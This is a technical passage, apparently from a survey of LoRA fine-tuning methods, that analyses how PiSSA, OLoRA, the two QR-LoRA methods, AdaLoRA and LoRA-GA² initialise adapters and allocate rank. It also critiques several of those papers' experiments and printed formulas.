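ΔW = BA − B₀A₀ = [B  B₀] [A ; −A₀]

The new factors have 2r columns and 2r rows, so an adapter trained at rank 16 is saved at rank 32 and takes up twice the space. To keep the scaling factor α/r unchanged, α must also double. BenjaminBossan (2024) notes in *ENH*, a code change to Hugging Face's library, that both r and α need adjusting in the saved settings.

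A saved rank of 32 therefore doesn't mean that the task needed 32 directions. In the example, conversion turns a rank-1 update into an adapter of nominal rank 4. PiSSA also trained only half as many parameters as an ordinary rank-32 adapter would have, because half of the saved numbers are the unchanged starting factors.

Those starting factors make it risky to judge the converted adapter one rank component at a time. In the example, the four products of a column and its matching row have norms of 9, 4.12, 9 and 4. The two components with norm 9 cancel exactly. The smallest component, with norm 4, cancels most of the one with norm 4.12, so deleting it to compress the adapter would increase the update's norm from 1 to 4.12.

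An SVD of the whole product avoids this problem, and it doesn't require building the full m by n matrix. A QR decomposition writes each enlarged factor as a matrix with perpendicular unit columns times a small triangular matrix:

[B  B₀] = Q₁R₁ and [A ; −A₀]ᵀ = Q₂R₂

The matrix R₁R₂ᵀ is only 2r × 2r and has the same non-zero singular values as the net update. Multiplying its left singular vectors by Q₁ and its right singular vectors by Q₂ gives the corresponding singular vectors of the update.

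Numerical precision matters here because the calculation subtracts two products that may be nearly equal. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next value after 2 is about 2.016. If training moves an entry from 2 to 2.005, saving it in this format rounds it back to 2. Ordinary LoRA loses less to rounding because B starts at zero, where the format can represent much smaller differences. Meng and colleagues stored their full-precision adapters as 32-bit numbers.

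He and colleagues point out that changing the base weight at the start requires extra storage, because the trained factors alone no longer work with the original model. They describe an alternative, NZLoRA, which starts both factors at random non-zero values and skips the subtraction. The model then begins slightly away from its pretrained state. Its stored product equals the whole change from the base weight, including the part due to the random start.

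### Saving and converting with Hugging Face's library

Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, PEFT, has settings for exact and fast PiSSA. Its list of initialisation options doesn't include MiLoRA, so the contents of a MiLoRA file depend on the code that produced it.

By default, the library saves a PiSSA adapter's trained factors without converting them. *Principal Singular values and Singular vectors Adaptation* explains that these factors must be combined with the residual model. To convert them, the user must give the saving function the path to a copy of the adapter from before training, and the function then writes the doubled factors.

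Skipping this step can cause errors in use as well as in analysis. In *Different Results When Predicting with Multiple LoRA Adapters in a Loop*, beyondguo (2024) reported loading several PiSSA adapters in turn onto one sentiment classifier. The first gave the expected predictions, but the fourth's predictions differed from those it gave when loaded alone. BenjaminBossan advised converting the adapters to stop them interfering with one another. The interference probably arose because loading each adapter subtracted a starting product from the same base model, so later adapters were added to a base weight that had already lost its largest components.

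By then the adapters had finished training, and beyondguo had not saved their starting states. BenjaminBossan replied that converting the adapters required either recreating those states exactly, with the same random seeds, or training again.

Someone who only wants to analyse the update may not need to retrain. With an exact SVD, the starting product can be recomputed from the original base weight alone and subtracted, provided that the last selected singular value differs from the next one. If the adapter used fast SVD, an exact recomputation only approximates the starting product, and the error passes directly into the estimated net update. This error matters most when the learned change is small.

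An adapter's settings file may not show whether the adapter was initialised with PiSSA. In the workflow that Meng and colleagues recommend, the user resets the initialisation setting to the library's default before saving the starting adapter, so that loading it doesn't trigger another SVD. An adapter trained from that copy can have the same settings as ordinary LoRA, even though its factors still hold the base weight's principal components.

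The weights are a more reliable guide. In a converted PiSSA file whose initialisation used an exact SVD, half of B's columns are perpendicular to one another, and their squared lengths are proportional to the base weight's r largest singular values. In an unconverted file from a short training run, the singular values of the stored product are close to those r values.

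## Starting from an orthonormal basis: OLoRA and other QR methods

PiSSA and MiLoRA select their starting directions by singular value, which requires an SVD. OLoRA (Orthonormal Low-Rank Adaptation) uses QR decomposition, which needs less computation and derives directions from the matrix's columns in the order they appear.

### QR decomposition and OLoRA's start

QR decomposition factors W₀ into a product QR. The columns of Q are orthonormal (perpendicular to each other and of length 1), and R is upper triangular (zero below the diagonal).

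One way to compute it is to work through the columns of W₀ from left to right. The first column, divided by its length, becomes the first column of Q. For each later column, we subtract its components along the columns of Q already found, then divide the remainder by its length to get the next column of Q. The entries of R are the amounts of each column of Q needed to rebuild each column of W₀.

Suppose W₀ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its first column, (1, 0), already has length 1. The second column, (1, 1), becomes (0, 1) once its component along the first is removed. Q is therefore the identity matrix, and R is W₀ itself.

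*OLoRA* (Büyükakyüz, 2024) sets B₀ to the first r columns of Q and A₀ to the first r rows of R, then subtracts sB₀A₀ from the frozen weight. As with PiSSA, the stored product therefore differs from the net update, whose rank can reach 2r. The paper's printed algorithm subtracts sB₀A₀ but adds back B₀A₀ without the s. Following it literally would change the model before training whenever s isn't 1, so both terms need the s.

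Büyükakyüz compared OLoRA with ordinary LoRA on five language models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, six question-answering tasks and two ranks. OLoRA scored higher in 53 of the 60 combinations, tied in one and scored lower in six, five of them on the yes/no task BoolQ. Büyükakyüz reports a single score for each combination, with no measure of variation between runs. For TinyLlama, four of OLoRA's six scores are identical at ranks 32 and 64, which would be unlikely if they came from separate runs.

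Büyükakyüz had noticed that OLoRA generally did better than LoRA at higher learning rates, and used a rate of 0.0003 for both to make the comparison fair. But a shared rate can suit one method better than the other, so the results don't show which would do better if each used its own best rate.

The runs also used a weight decay of 0.1, which by itself would shrink OLoRA's starting product by about 6% over 1,000 steps at that learning rate.

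### Directions that depend on column order

Büyükakyüz makes two claims that are not true in general. The first is that the columns of Q are the left singular vectors of W₀, its output directions in the SVD. The second is that the singular values of the truncated product B₀A₀ are a subset of those of W₀, which Büyükakyüz suggests helps to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

The 2 by 2 matrix above is a counterexample to both. With r = 1, the truncated product has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Its only nonzero singular value is √2, or about 1.414, while the singular values of W₀ are 1.618 and 0.618. The first column of Q is (1, 0), about 32 degrees from the leading left singular vector, (0.85, 0.53).

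The truncated product is W₀ projected orthogonally onto r output directions. This projection can't lengthen any vector, so the product's kth largest singular value is still at most the kth largest of W₀.

Even when the columns of Q are singular vectors, the first r needn't be the ones with the largest singular values. If W₀ is diagonal with entries 1, 3 and 10, then Q is the identity matrix, and OLoRA with r = 1 selects the component with singular value 1, as MiLoRA would. If the input units are numbered in the opposite order, the columns of W₀ are reversed and OLoRA selects the component with singular value 10, as PiSSA would. The network computes the same function if the preceding layer's outputs are renumbered to match, and an SVD would find the same components either way.

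If the first r columns of W₀ are linearly independent, the first r columns of Q span the same subspace. OLoRA therefore favours the output directions that the first r input units already contribute to. With s = 1, the first r columns of the frozen residual are exactly zero, so the layer's response to those units comes entirely from the adapter.

In a real layer this choice is arbitrary, but it still favours the strong output directions of W₀ because they contribute more to each column. In the LLaMA2-7B query matrix from the previous section, the columns taken together have 20% of their squared length in the strongest 1.6% of the output directions. Unless the first columns are unusual, OLoRA's start should lean towards the principal directions without matching them.

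### All the magnitude in one factor

PiSSA gives each factor the square root of every singular value. In OLoRA, the columns of B₀ have length 1, so A₀ contains all the magnitude. This difference changes the first training step even when both methods start from the same product B₀A₀.

In the first-order formula, A₀ᵀA₀ weights the gradient on the input side and B₀B₀ᵀ weights it on the output side. For a selected component with singular value σ, PiSSA applies a weight of σ on both sides. If OLoRA selects the same component, it applies a weight of σ² on the input side and 1 on the output side.

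The table uses the earlier three-by-three example, where the weight is diagonal with entries 10, 3 and 1, r = 1, and every entry of the gradient is 1. Both methods select the component with singular value 10.

| | PiSSA | OLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entry of B₀ | 3.16 | 1 |
| Non-zero entry of A₀ | 3.16 | 10 |
| Update's singular values, gradient descent | 27.3η and 7.3η | 173.8η and 1.15η |
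| Update's singular values, Adam | 8.6η and 2.3η | 17.9η and 1.1η |

Under gradient descent, OLoRA's update has an effective rank of about 1.04, compared with 1.67 for PiSSA. Its leading input direction is almost exactly the first axis, which the initialisation selected, while its leading output direction is close to the gradient's. In this respect it resembles ordinary LoRA's first step. Adam reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it.

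### Two methods called QR-LoRA

Two unrelated methods from 2025 have the name QR-LoRA, and both fix directions throughout training instead of only at the start.

*QR-LoRA* (Liang and Bharadwaj, 2025) uses column pivoting, so the result doesn't depend on how the columns are numbered. At each step, pivoting picks the column with the largest remainder after subtracting its components along the directions already found. For the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 3 and 10, it picks the column containing 10 first. The resulting directions still aren't singular vectors in general. For the 2 by 2 matrix above, pivoting starts from the longer column, (1, 1), and the truncated product has a singular value of 1.581, which is closer to the true 1.618 than OLoRA's 1.414.

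The update is

ΔW = λ₁q₁r₁ + λ₂q₂r₂ + …

where each q is a column of Q and each r a row of R. Training changes only the scalars λ. The adapter can therefore strengthen or weaken fixed pieces of the base weight, but it can't connect directions in a new way, however long training lasts.

Here the update's rank gives almost no information about the task. One attention matrix in RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) kept 150 of its 768 directions, so its update could have rank 150 with only 150 trained numbers. If training set every λ to 0.1, the update's singular values would be a tenth of those of the truncated base weight.

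The smallest version trains 601 parameters in total. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 82.09%, the same as a LoRA adapter with 92,160 parameters and slightly above full fine-tuning at 81.67%. But every method started from a model that Liang and Bharadwaj had already fine-tuned for three epochs, and they give no score for that model alone, so the 601 parameters may have added very little to it.

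Other results are consistent with this. A version with 1,311 parameters scored within 0.05 points of LoRA on MNLI's main test, whether both were trained on 2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 examples. With 2,000 examples, full fine-tuning beat both by more than four points. On the paraphrase task MRPC, more than doubling the number of trained scalars left the score unchanged at 88.73%. Liang and Bharadwaj acknowledge that their evaluation may be too coarse to detect differences between settings.

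The other method, *QR-LoRA* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), is for image generation. It takes the r principal components of the base weight by SVD, then applies QR to the matrix VS, whose columns are the input directions multiplied by their singular values. Those columns are already perpendicular, so QR only rescales them to length 1, and Q equals V up to signs. The method then freezes Q and R and trains an addition to R, ΔR, that starts at zero. Multiplying this out gives an ordinary adapter with A frozen at the r principal input directions and B trained from zero.

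Yang and colleagues also trained Q and R directly on different images. Across images, cosine similarity was close to 1 for the Q matrices, above 0.75 for the R matrices and below 0.2 for ΔR. Yang and colleagues interpret the stable Q as a basis that suits every task, and the low similarity of ΔR as a sign that it separates content from style.

The starting values can explain much of this contrast. All the Q matrices started from the same values, and so did all the R matrices, whereas ΔR excludes the starting value. A fairer comparison would first subtract the starting R from each trained R. Two large unrelated matrices would also be expected to have low similarity, so low similarity alone doesn't show that the adapters learned separable features.

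### A theorem about orthonormal rows

Zhang and colleagues, whose reinforcement-learning runs came up earlier, give a theoretical argument for orthonormal starts. They keep B₀ = 0 and ask which A₀ brings LoRA closest to full fine-tuning. Their theorem makes two assumptions: the gradient G never has a norm above M, and the loss is L-smooth, which limits how fast its gradient can change as the layer's outputs change. For T steps of gradient descent at a small enough learning rate η,

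(1/T)‖W_LoRA − W_full‖_F ≤ MηΓ‖I − A₀ᵀA₀‖₂ + O(η²)

The two terms on the left are the weights after T steps. Γ depends on L, η, T and the size of the layer's input, but not on A₀. The norm ‖·‖₂ is the largest singular value.

The proof compares LoRA with full fine-tuning step by step. While A has barely moved, each LoRA step is the full fine-tuning step multiplied by A₀ᵀA₀, so each step adds at most ηM‖I − A₀ᵀA₀‖₂ to the gap between them. Γ accounts for how earlier gaps change later gradients. The norm ‖I − A₀ᵀA₀‖₂ is at least 1 because A₀ᵀA₀ sends some input directions to zero, and it is exactly 1 when the rows of A₀ are orthonormal.

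However, many other initialisations also reach this minimum, because the factor equals 1 whenever no singular value of A₀ exceeds √2. Zhang and colleagues define ordinary LoRA's A₀ as Gaussian with variance 1/n. With r = 16 and n = 1,536, its singular values are typically between 0.9 and 1.1, so the factor is typically 1 here too. It is also 1 for A₀ = 0, which would prevent the adapter from training. Orthonormal rows therefore minimise the bound, but the theorem doesn't show that they are better than the usual initialisation.

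The squared error summed over all input directions is slightly lower with orthonormal rows. In a layer of this size, it is about 1,527 for the default uniform start in Hugging Face's library and 1,520 for orthonormal rows. All of the remaining error comes from the 1,520 directions that a rank-16 adapter can't reach at first.

The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent and s = 1, whereas the experiments used AdamW and s = 2. Under gradient descent, s = 2 would multiply A₀ᵀA₀ by 4 and change the factor for orthonormal rows from 1 to 3.

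### Experiments with orthonormal rows

Zhang and colleagues tested two initialisations with B₀ = 0. LoRA-RLPO sets A₀ to the r principal input directions of the base weight, and LoRA-RLMO sets it to the r minor ones. Neither uses the singular values or changes the frozen weight. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Ordinary LoRA | LoRA-RLPO (principal) | LoRA-RLMO (minor) |
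|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on maths, 1.5B model | 62.40 | 65.03 | 63.76 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths, 7B model | 30.39 | 35.96 | 32.42 |
| Reinforcement learning on code, 3B model | 43.44 | 45.67 | 46.11 |
| Supervised training, GSM8K, 7B model | 23.96 | 29.74 | 33.61 |

Both initialisations beat ordinary LoRA in every row. On the 7B model, they also beat it in reinforcement learning at each of three learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001, which is a stronger test than OLoRA's single rate. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. In the first row, ordinary LoRA's standard deviation was 2.96 points, more than either method's lead. The principal directions did better on maths under reinforcement learning, while the minor ones did better in the other two rows.

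To separate the effect of orthonormality from the choice of directions, Zhang and colleagues built two orthonormal initialisations that don't depend on the base weight. One uses cosine waves across the input units. The other applies a wavelet transform to a Gaussian matrix and then orthonormalises the rows. Because the wavelet transform is orthonormal, its output is still a Gaussian matrix, so the second initialisation amounts to random orthonormal directions.

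Both outperformed ordinary LoRA on most of the maths benchmarks. LoRA-RLMO did about as well as they did, and LoRA-RLPO did better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that orthonormality helps by itself and that the principal directions add a further benefit. The second conclusion fits the comparison well, but the first is harder to explain because a Gaussian A₀ of this shape is already nearly orthonormal. If the baseline instead used the library's default uniform distribution, its rows would have been about 0.58 times as long, and the difference in performance could come from row length.

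The same paper compares PiSSA with a method it calls OLoRA, and finds that under reinforcement learning OLoRA collapses later and less severely. But this version sets B₀ to the principal output directions and A₀ to the principal input directions, all with length 1, so neither factor carries the base weight's magnitude. It also uses no QR decomposition. In the diagonal example with entries 10, 3 and 1, the first gradient-descent step from Büyükakyüz's start is about 61 times as large as the step from this one, so the stability that Zhang and colleagues observed may not extend to OLoRA as Büyükakyüz defined it.

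## Pruning rank to a budget: AdaLoRA

PiSSA, MiLoRA and OLoRA choose an adapter's starting directions but do not change its rank. AdaLoRA (Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation) takes no directions from the base weight. It starts every adapter with more rank than the user wants to keep, then removes directions during training until the total rank across the model reaches a budget the user set in advance. Training determines which directions remain and in which matrices.

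### An update written like an SVD

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AdaLoRA*, write the update as a product of three factors:

ΔW = PΛQ = λ₁p₁q₁ + λ₂p₂q₂ + …

P is m × r, Q is r × n, and Λ is diagonal. Each diagonal entry λ forms a "triplet" with the matching column p of P and row q of Q. The product PΛQ resembles an SVD, except that λ can be negative, in which case its absolute value serves as the singular value. The usual scaling factor s also multiplies the product, and we take s = 1 here.

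P and Q start as Gaussian random matrices and Λ starts at zero, so the stored product equals the net update throughout training, as in ordinary LoRA.

The first training step is more restricted than in ordinary LoRA. The task gradient for P is GQᵀΛ, which is zero while Λ is zero, and the task gradient for Q is zero for the same reason. Only the λ's have a nonzero task gradient, pᵀGqᵀ for each. The first update is therefore a weighted sum of r rank-one matrices whose input and output directions are both random. Adam changes every λ by about η, and high-dimensional random vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so the update starts with r almost equal singular values and an effective rank close to r on any task.

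The random directions may not last until pruning begins. A typical entry of a unit column with 768 entries is about 0.036, so at a learning rate of 0.0005 Adam could change it by its own size in about 72 steps. Zhang and colleagues warmed up for hundreds or thousands of steps before pruning anything.

### When Λ holds true singular values

AdaLoRA pushes P and Q towards the orthonormal directions of a true SVD by adding a penalty to the training loss:

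R = ‖PᵀP − I‖²_F + ‖QQᵀ − I‖²_F

A coefficient γ, between 0.1 and 0.5 in the paper's experiments, sets the strength of the orthogonality penalty. If the directions aren't orthonormal, reading the rank and spectrum of the update from Λ can give wrong values for both. Suppose two triplets have λ's of 3 and 4, the same output direction and perpendicular input directions, with all directions of unit length. Λ then has two non-zero entries, but the update has rank 1, and its only non-zero singular value is 5.

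In a run on SST-2, a sentiment task, Zhang and colleagues found that each of the two terms fell to very small values, such as 0.001, early in training. At 0.001, the singular values of P and Q lie within about 1.6% of 1, so the singular values of the update differ from the sorted absolute values of the λ's by at most about 3%. The directions are less certain, because when two λ's are nearly equal, a slight departure from orthonormality can mix their triplets.

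Implementations can apply the penalty differently. The code in the *AdaLoRA* documentation for MindNLP, another fine-tuning library, averages the unsquared norms over all the factors. With 72 adapted matrices and the default coefficient of 0.5, each factor's norm has a weight of about 0.0035. Compared with the paper's formula at γ = 0.1, this pushes less strongly toward orthogonality for any factor whose error norm exceeds about 0.017. Computing PᵀP and QQᵀ for a saved adapter shows whether P and Q are close enough to orthogonal for Λ to be reliable. An SVD of the whole product gives the singular values whether or not they are.

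### Scoring the triplets

To decide what to prune, AdaLoRA first computes a sensitivity for every trainable number w in the adapter:

I(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|

This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss L would change if w became zero. Because a single batch gives a noisy estimate, AdaLoRA keeps a running average Ī and a running measure of variation Ū:

Ī ← β₁Ī + (1 − β₁)I
Ū ← β₂Ū + (1 − β₂)|I − Ī|

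Both β's are 0.85, so the influence of an old batch halves in a little over four steps. The importance of w is the product s(w) = Ī · Ū. A triplet's score is the sum of the importance of its λ, the average importance of the entries in p, and the average importance of the entries in q.

Multiplying by Ū raises the score of parameters whose sensitivity fluctuates. A parameter with constant sensitivity would score zero, however large that sensitivity was. If Ū is proportional to Ī, the product is proportional to Ī² and ranks individual parameters in the same order as Ī.

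The λ term probably dominates the sum. Scaling p changes the update in the same way as scaling λ, so the signed products of weight and gradient over p's entries add up to the product for λ. But the score averages over those entries. If the gradient noise is independent across 768 entries, a typical entry has about 4% of λ's sensitivity. It then has about 0.1% of λ's importance, because s multiplies two such quantities. This estimate leaves out the gradient of the penalty.

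AdaLoRA then ranks the triplets from all the matrices in one list, keeps the λ's of the top b, and sets the rest to zero. A truncated SVD would instead keep the largest singular values of each matrix. Suppose one triplet has λ = 2 and a gradient of 0.01, and another has λ = 0.5 and a gradient of 0.1, so their sensitivities are 0.02 and 0.05. If there is room for only one and variation is proportional to the average, AdaLoRA keeps the smaller λ, and the update's norm falls from 2.06 to 0.5. Pruning can therefore create a gap in the middle of an AdaLoRA spectrum with no change in what the task required.

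First-order sensitivity can also underestimate a parameter's importance. If the loss is ½(λ − 2)², training should bring λ to 2, where the gradient and the sensitivity are both zero, even though deleting λ would raise the loss by 2. In practice, gradients vary between batches and the absolute value stops them from cancelling, so a well-fitted λ still receives a positive score.

### Pruning and recovery

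AdaLoRA prunes a component by zeroing its λ but keeps p and q, so λ still has the gradient pᵀGqᵀ and can grow again. Pruning a component of ordinary LoRA zeroes both its column of B and its row of A, after which neither can train again.

The chance that a pruned λ recovers depends on the interval between prunings. On the sentence-inference task MNLI, Zhang and colleagues pruned every 100 steps, so at a learning rate of 0.0005 a zeroed λ could grow to about 0.05 before the next ranking. On RTE, a much smaller task of the same kind, they pruned at every step. The printed algorithm computes sensitivities before the gradient step, when a pruned λ is still exactly zero. With pruning at every step, its task sensitivity therefore stays zero until it returns, and it is ranked on what remains of its old average.

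The example code in Hugging Face's *AdaLoRA* documentation updates the parameters before it calls the pruning function. A pruned λ therefore grows for one step before it is scored, but it is still ranked against λ's that have grown for the whole run. Hugging Face's implementation also prunes at every step by default.

Pruned triplets can no longer recover once the final phase of training begins, because MindNLP's code then sets the same λ's to zero after every step. Gradient descent alone would almost never leave a λ at exactly zero, so the exact zeros in an AdaLoRA spectrum come from this masking. According to a comment in the code, the developers would have preferred to remove the pruned triplets during training, but doing so stopped the remaining parameters from updating. The code also includes a function that drops these triplets from the saved weights, so files saved with it have matrices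 of different ranks and no zeros.

### The budget schedule

The budget b(t) is the number of non-zero λ's allowed across all matrices at step t. It stays at b(0) for a warm-up of tᵢ steps, falls along a cubic curve, and stays at its final value b(T) for the last t_f of the T steps. During the decline, the formula should be

b(t) = b(T) + (b(0) − b(T)) · (1 − (t − tᵢ)/(T − tᵢ − t_f))³

The AdaLoRA paper's appendix has t − tᵢ − t_f in the numerator instead. With that numerator, the curve starts above b(0) and ends above b(T), which contradicts the paper's description. Hugging Face describes a budget that is constant for tᵢ steps and then decreases until step T − t_f, which matches the corrected formula.

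The misprint would matter in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained on MNLI for seven epochs in batches of 32, or about 86,000 steps, with 8,000 for the warm-up and 50,000 for the final phase. For a budget meant to fall from 288 to 144, the printed formula gives about 3,260 at the start of the decline and 960 at the end. Since the model has only 288 λ's, AdaLoRA would prune none of them until step 36,000 and then remove half at once.

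The figures 288 and 144 come from DeBERTaV3-base, a 184-million-parameter language model in which AdaLoRA adapts 72 matrices. An initial rank of 4 gives 288 λ's, and a final average rank of 2 leaves 144. Under the corrected formula, about 205 remain a quarter of the way through the decline, 162 halfway and 146 at three quarters. AdaLoRA has made seven eighths of the cut by the halfway point, which in the MNLI run is around step 22,000, about a quarter of the way through training. Later recoveries can change which λ's are kept, but most of the reduction depends on scores from early in the run.

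By default, Hugging Face's implementation has no warm-up and no final phase, so pruning begins while the triplets are still close to random. According to the documentation, a warm-up lets the adapters learn something before their rank falls. The library also relies on the training script to call the pruning function at every step. Without this call, every adapter stays at its initial rank, 12 by default, whatever target is in the settings file. In MindNLP's version, the same function writes the list of surviving triplets into the settings, so an empty list suggests that no pruning took place.

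### What the budget fixes

With the settings above, the final total is 144 on every task. RTE has 2,500 training examples and MNLI has 393,000, but at this budget both end with an average rank of 2. The total therefore doesn't measure how many directions either task needs.

The matrices also share one budget, so one can keep an extra λ only if another loses one. If a matrix ends at rank 1, its other triplets scored below the global cut-off, but they may still have been useful. No matrix can end above its initial rank. When that rank is 4 and half of the matrices keep all 4 triplets, they use up the budget and the other half must keep nothing.

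The budget counts singular values rather than parameters. In DeBERTaV3-base, a triplet has 1,537 parameters for an attention matrix and 3,841 for a larger feed-forward matrix. If the 144 retained triplets included every feed-forward triplet, they would have about 443,000 parameters in total, a third more than with a uniform rank of 2. AdaLoRA also trains all 288 triplets during the warm-up, so a comparison with rank-2 LoRA doesn't match the number of trained parameters throughout the run.

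The budget leaves the sizes of the surviving λ's free, so a matrix's effective rank still depends on training.

### Evidence that the allocation is learned

Scores depend on gradients from the task's data, so the allocation could differ between tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested whether their score works better than simpler ones. The table gives results at the largest budget, 0.65% of the model's parameters. Results for RTE and SST-2 are accuracies, and those for CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, are correlations multiplied by 100.

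| Method | SST-2 | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA with the full score | 96.10 | 88.09 | 71.45 |
| AdaLoRA with raw sensitivity | 95.64 | 88.10 | 70.19 |
| AdaLoRA with the size of λ | 95.87 | 88.00 | 70.38 |
| Ordinary LoRA, pruned with the full score | 94.95 | 87.00 | 69.57 |

The full score clearly beats the size of λ only on CoLA, where the gap widens to about 2.6 points at the smallest budget. Its lead of 0.23 points on SST-2 amounts to two of the 872 test sentences, and its lead on RTE is less than one example.

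Chen and Garner (2024), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation*, repeated the comparison with IVON, an optimiser that estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each parameter instead of a single value. This let them rank triplets by the signal-to-noise ratio |μ|/σ, a common pruning criterion for Bayesian networks, or by either part of it alone. They fine-tuned the same DeBERTa model on eight GLUE tasks with five random seeds:

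| Optimiser and score | Average, target rank 2 | Average, target rank 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, Adam | 88.54 | 88.59 |
| Adam, AdaLoRA's sensitivity score | 88.98 | 89.09 |
| IVON, AdaLoRA's sensitivity score | 88.97 | 89.00 |
| IVON, signal-to-noise ratio | 89.23 | 89.01 |
| IVON, magnitude only | 89.18 | 89.06 |
| IVON, certainty only (1/σ) | 88.95 | 88.86 |

Magnitude alone slightly outperformed sensitivity at both ranks, the reverse of the earlier ablation's result. Chen and Garner conclude that magnitude is the main sign of a parameter's importance. They note that pruning removed only a third of the initial rank, which may be too little to separate the better scores from the worse ones.

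Their analysis explains why sensitivity works. In IVON, 1/σ grows with the curvature of the loss, which the average squared gradient approximates. The gradient's size is therefore comparable to 1/σ, which makes |w · ∂L/∂w| comparable to |μ|/σ. This also explains why well-fitted parameters scored highly in the earlier example, since a steep minimum produces large gradients on individual batches even when their average is zero.

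The last row of the table weakens the case for allocation. Ranking by certainty alone spread the ranks almost evenly over the matrices, yet beat ordinary LoRA by 0.41 and 0.27 points. Chen and Garner take this as a sign that certainty is related to importance. But if a nearly even allocation produces most of the gain, AdaLoRA's advantage may come mostly from its three-factor form. The baseline's use of Adam is unlikely to explain the gap, since AdaLoRA scored about the same with either optimiser.

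The original paper has similar evidence. On SST-2 at the largest budget, Zhang and colleagues measured 94.95% for LoRA, 95.53% for the three-factor form with the penalty but no pruning, and 96.10% for AdaLoRA. The unpruned form thus accounts for about half of AdaLoRA's gain over LoRA at that budget, and about three quarters at the smallest budget. On MNLI it accounts for only 0.05 of a 0.20-point gain. Removing the penalty but keeping the pruning lowered AdaLoRA to 95.10% on SST-2 and to 90.43% on MNLI, below LoRA's 90.57%.

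### The same map on every task

AdaLoRA assigns different ranks to different layers and matrix types, and these ranks may seem to show where the task changed the model. Zhang and colleagues report that AdaLoRA always gave more rank to feed-forward matrices and to the top layers, across budgets, tasks and models.

In a separate test on MNLI, AdaLoRA placed ordinary LoRA adapters with a fixed number of parameters in only one type of matrix or only some layers. Adapting feed-forward matrices worked better than adapting attention matrices, and top layers better than bottom ones, which matches the pattern. The score therefore seems to find places where an adapter is useful. But if every task produces the same pattern, we can learn little about a particular task from it. The pattern could come from the pretrained model, the score or the optimiser.

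Chen and Garner's maps show that the choice of optimiser affects how rank is distributed. Adam and IVON gave visibly different rank distributions with the same model, MNLI data and sensitivity score. With IVON, scoring by sensitivity, magnitude or signal-to-noise ratio gave similar distributions.

*Rethinking Adapter Placement*, by a different group (Zhang and colleagues), provides evidence for the role of the pretrained model. They estimated how much gradient an ordinary LoRA adapter would receive in each of 252 matrices of the language model Qwen3-8B. During training on an instruction dataset, one feed-forward matrix in layer 6 received 14.7% to 18.2% of the total, compared with the 0.4% it would receive if the gradient were spread evenly. The same matrix ranked first before any fine-tuning and on all four datasets they tried. In Llama-3.1-8B, the peak was in layer 1. A single adapter there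 averaged 61.8 after instruction tuning, compared with 58.2 for adapters throughout the model.

These peaks are in shallow layers, whereas AdaLoRA favoured the top ones. The two results needn't conflict, because the models and the methods differ. AdaLoRA multiplies gradients by adapter weights during training, while the other method measures gradients before training. Each method's preferred location stayed the same when the task changed.

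### Choosing ranks before training

Another way to allocate rank is to measure the task's gradients first. *LoRA-GA²* (He and Fan, 2026) trains all the model's weights for 64 steps, averages the gradients, and restores the original weights. For each matrix, it then calculates sensitivity, which is the average of |W₀ · G| over the entries, where G is now the averaged gradient. It also calculates the effective rank of G, which estimates how many directions the update needs.

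The method rescales each matrix's effective rank and sensitivity to run from 0 to 1 across the model, then multiplies them. It gives an m × n matrix a rank proportional to this product divided by √(m + n), where the division keeps large matrices from using up the budget. For two matrices with equal shapes and sensitivities, rescaled effective ranks of 1 and 0.25 give ranks in a ratio of 4 to 1. Finally, the method rounds the ranks down and limits them to between 4 and 32, around a reference rank of 8.

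This rule uses more information about the task's gradient than a uniform rank does, but it has its own biases. On every task, the rescaling gives a score of zero, and therefore the minimum rank, to whichever matrix comes last on either measure. Sensitivity also depends on the size of the base weight's entries, which pretraining fixed. The method sets ranks after 64 steps, so they can't reflect anything the adapter learns later.

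He and Fan tested the allocation with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with three seeds:

| Allocation | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rank | 72.40 ± 1.32 | 48.88 ± 0.63 |
| Sensitivity only | 72.98 ± 0.65 | 48.17 ± 2.28 |
| Effective rank only | 73.51 ± 0.51 | 48.78 ± 1.00 |
| Both | 73.94 ± 0.48 | 49.85 ± 0.33 |

All four rows use the method's other main component, which initialises the factors from the SVD of the averaged gradient. The combined rule gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and about 1 on HumanEval, which is modest given the variation between seeds. Sensitivity alone was no better than a uniform rank on HumanEval. Removing the SVD initialisation lowered the GSM8K score by about 5 points, so in this method the choice of starting directions mattered more than the allocation of rank.

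### AdaLoRA against uniform rank

In the original experiments, AdaLoRA averaged 89.31 on GLUE, against 88.34 for rank-8 LoRA with a similar final number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each method. He and Fan's newer comparison used the same rate for both and gave mixed results:

| Test | Ordinary LoRA | AdaLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 67.78 | 70.63 |
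| HumanEval, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.09 | 41.46 |
| Five GLUE tasks, T5-Base | 85.29 | 81.62 |
| Seven image tasks, CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 89.08 | 79.79 |

The GLUE row probably overstates LoRA's lead. On two of the five tasks, He and Fan list LoRA scores and standard deviations identical to those for full fine-tuning, which looks like a copying error. On the other three, LoRA and AdaLoRA differ by at most 0.35 points.

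The learning rate could explain much of the gap on images. Once the directions in P and Q have length 1, the penalty keeps them from growing, so Adam can raise a singular value by only about η per step. In ordinary LoRA, Adam can move all 768 entries in a column of B by η at once, which can raise a singular value by up to 16η when a row of A has its default length of 0.58. The image runs lasted roughly 1,000 steps at a peak rate of 0.0001, so AdaLoRA's λ's could reach at most about 0.1. Zhang and colleagues had used higher rates on GLUE, between 0.0005 and 0.0022. On traffic signs, CLIP scored 35% without fine-tuning, 59% with AdaLoRA and 97% with LoRA, as one would expect if AdaLoRA's update had not had time to grow.

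## What has been measured: the update follows the method

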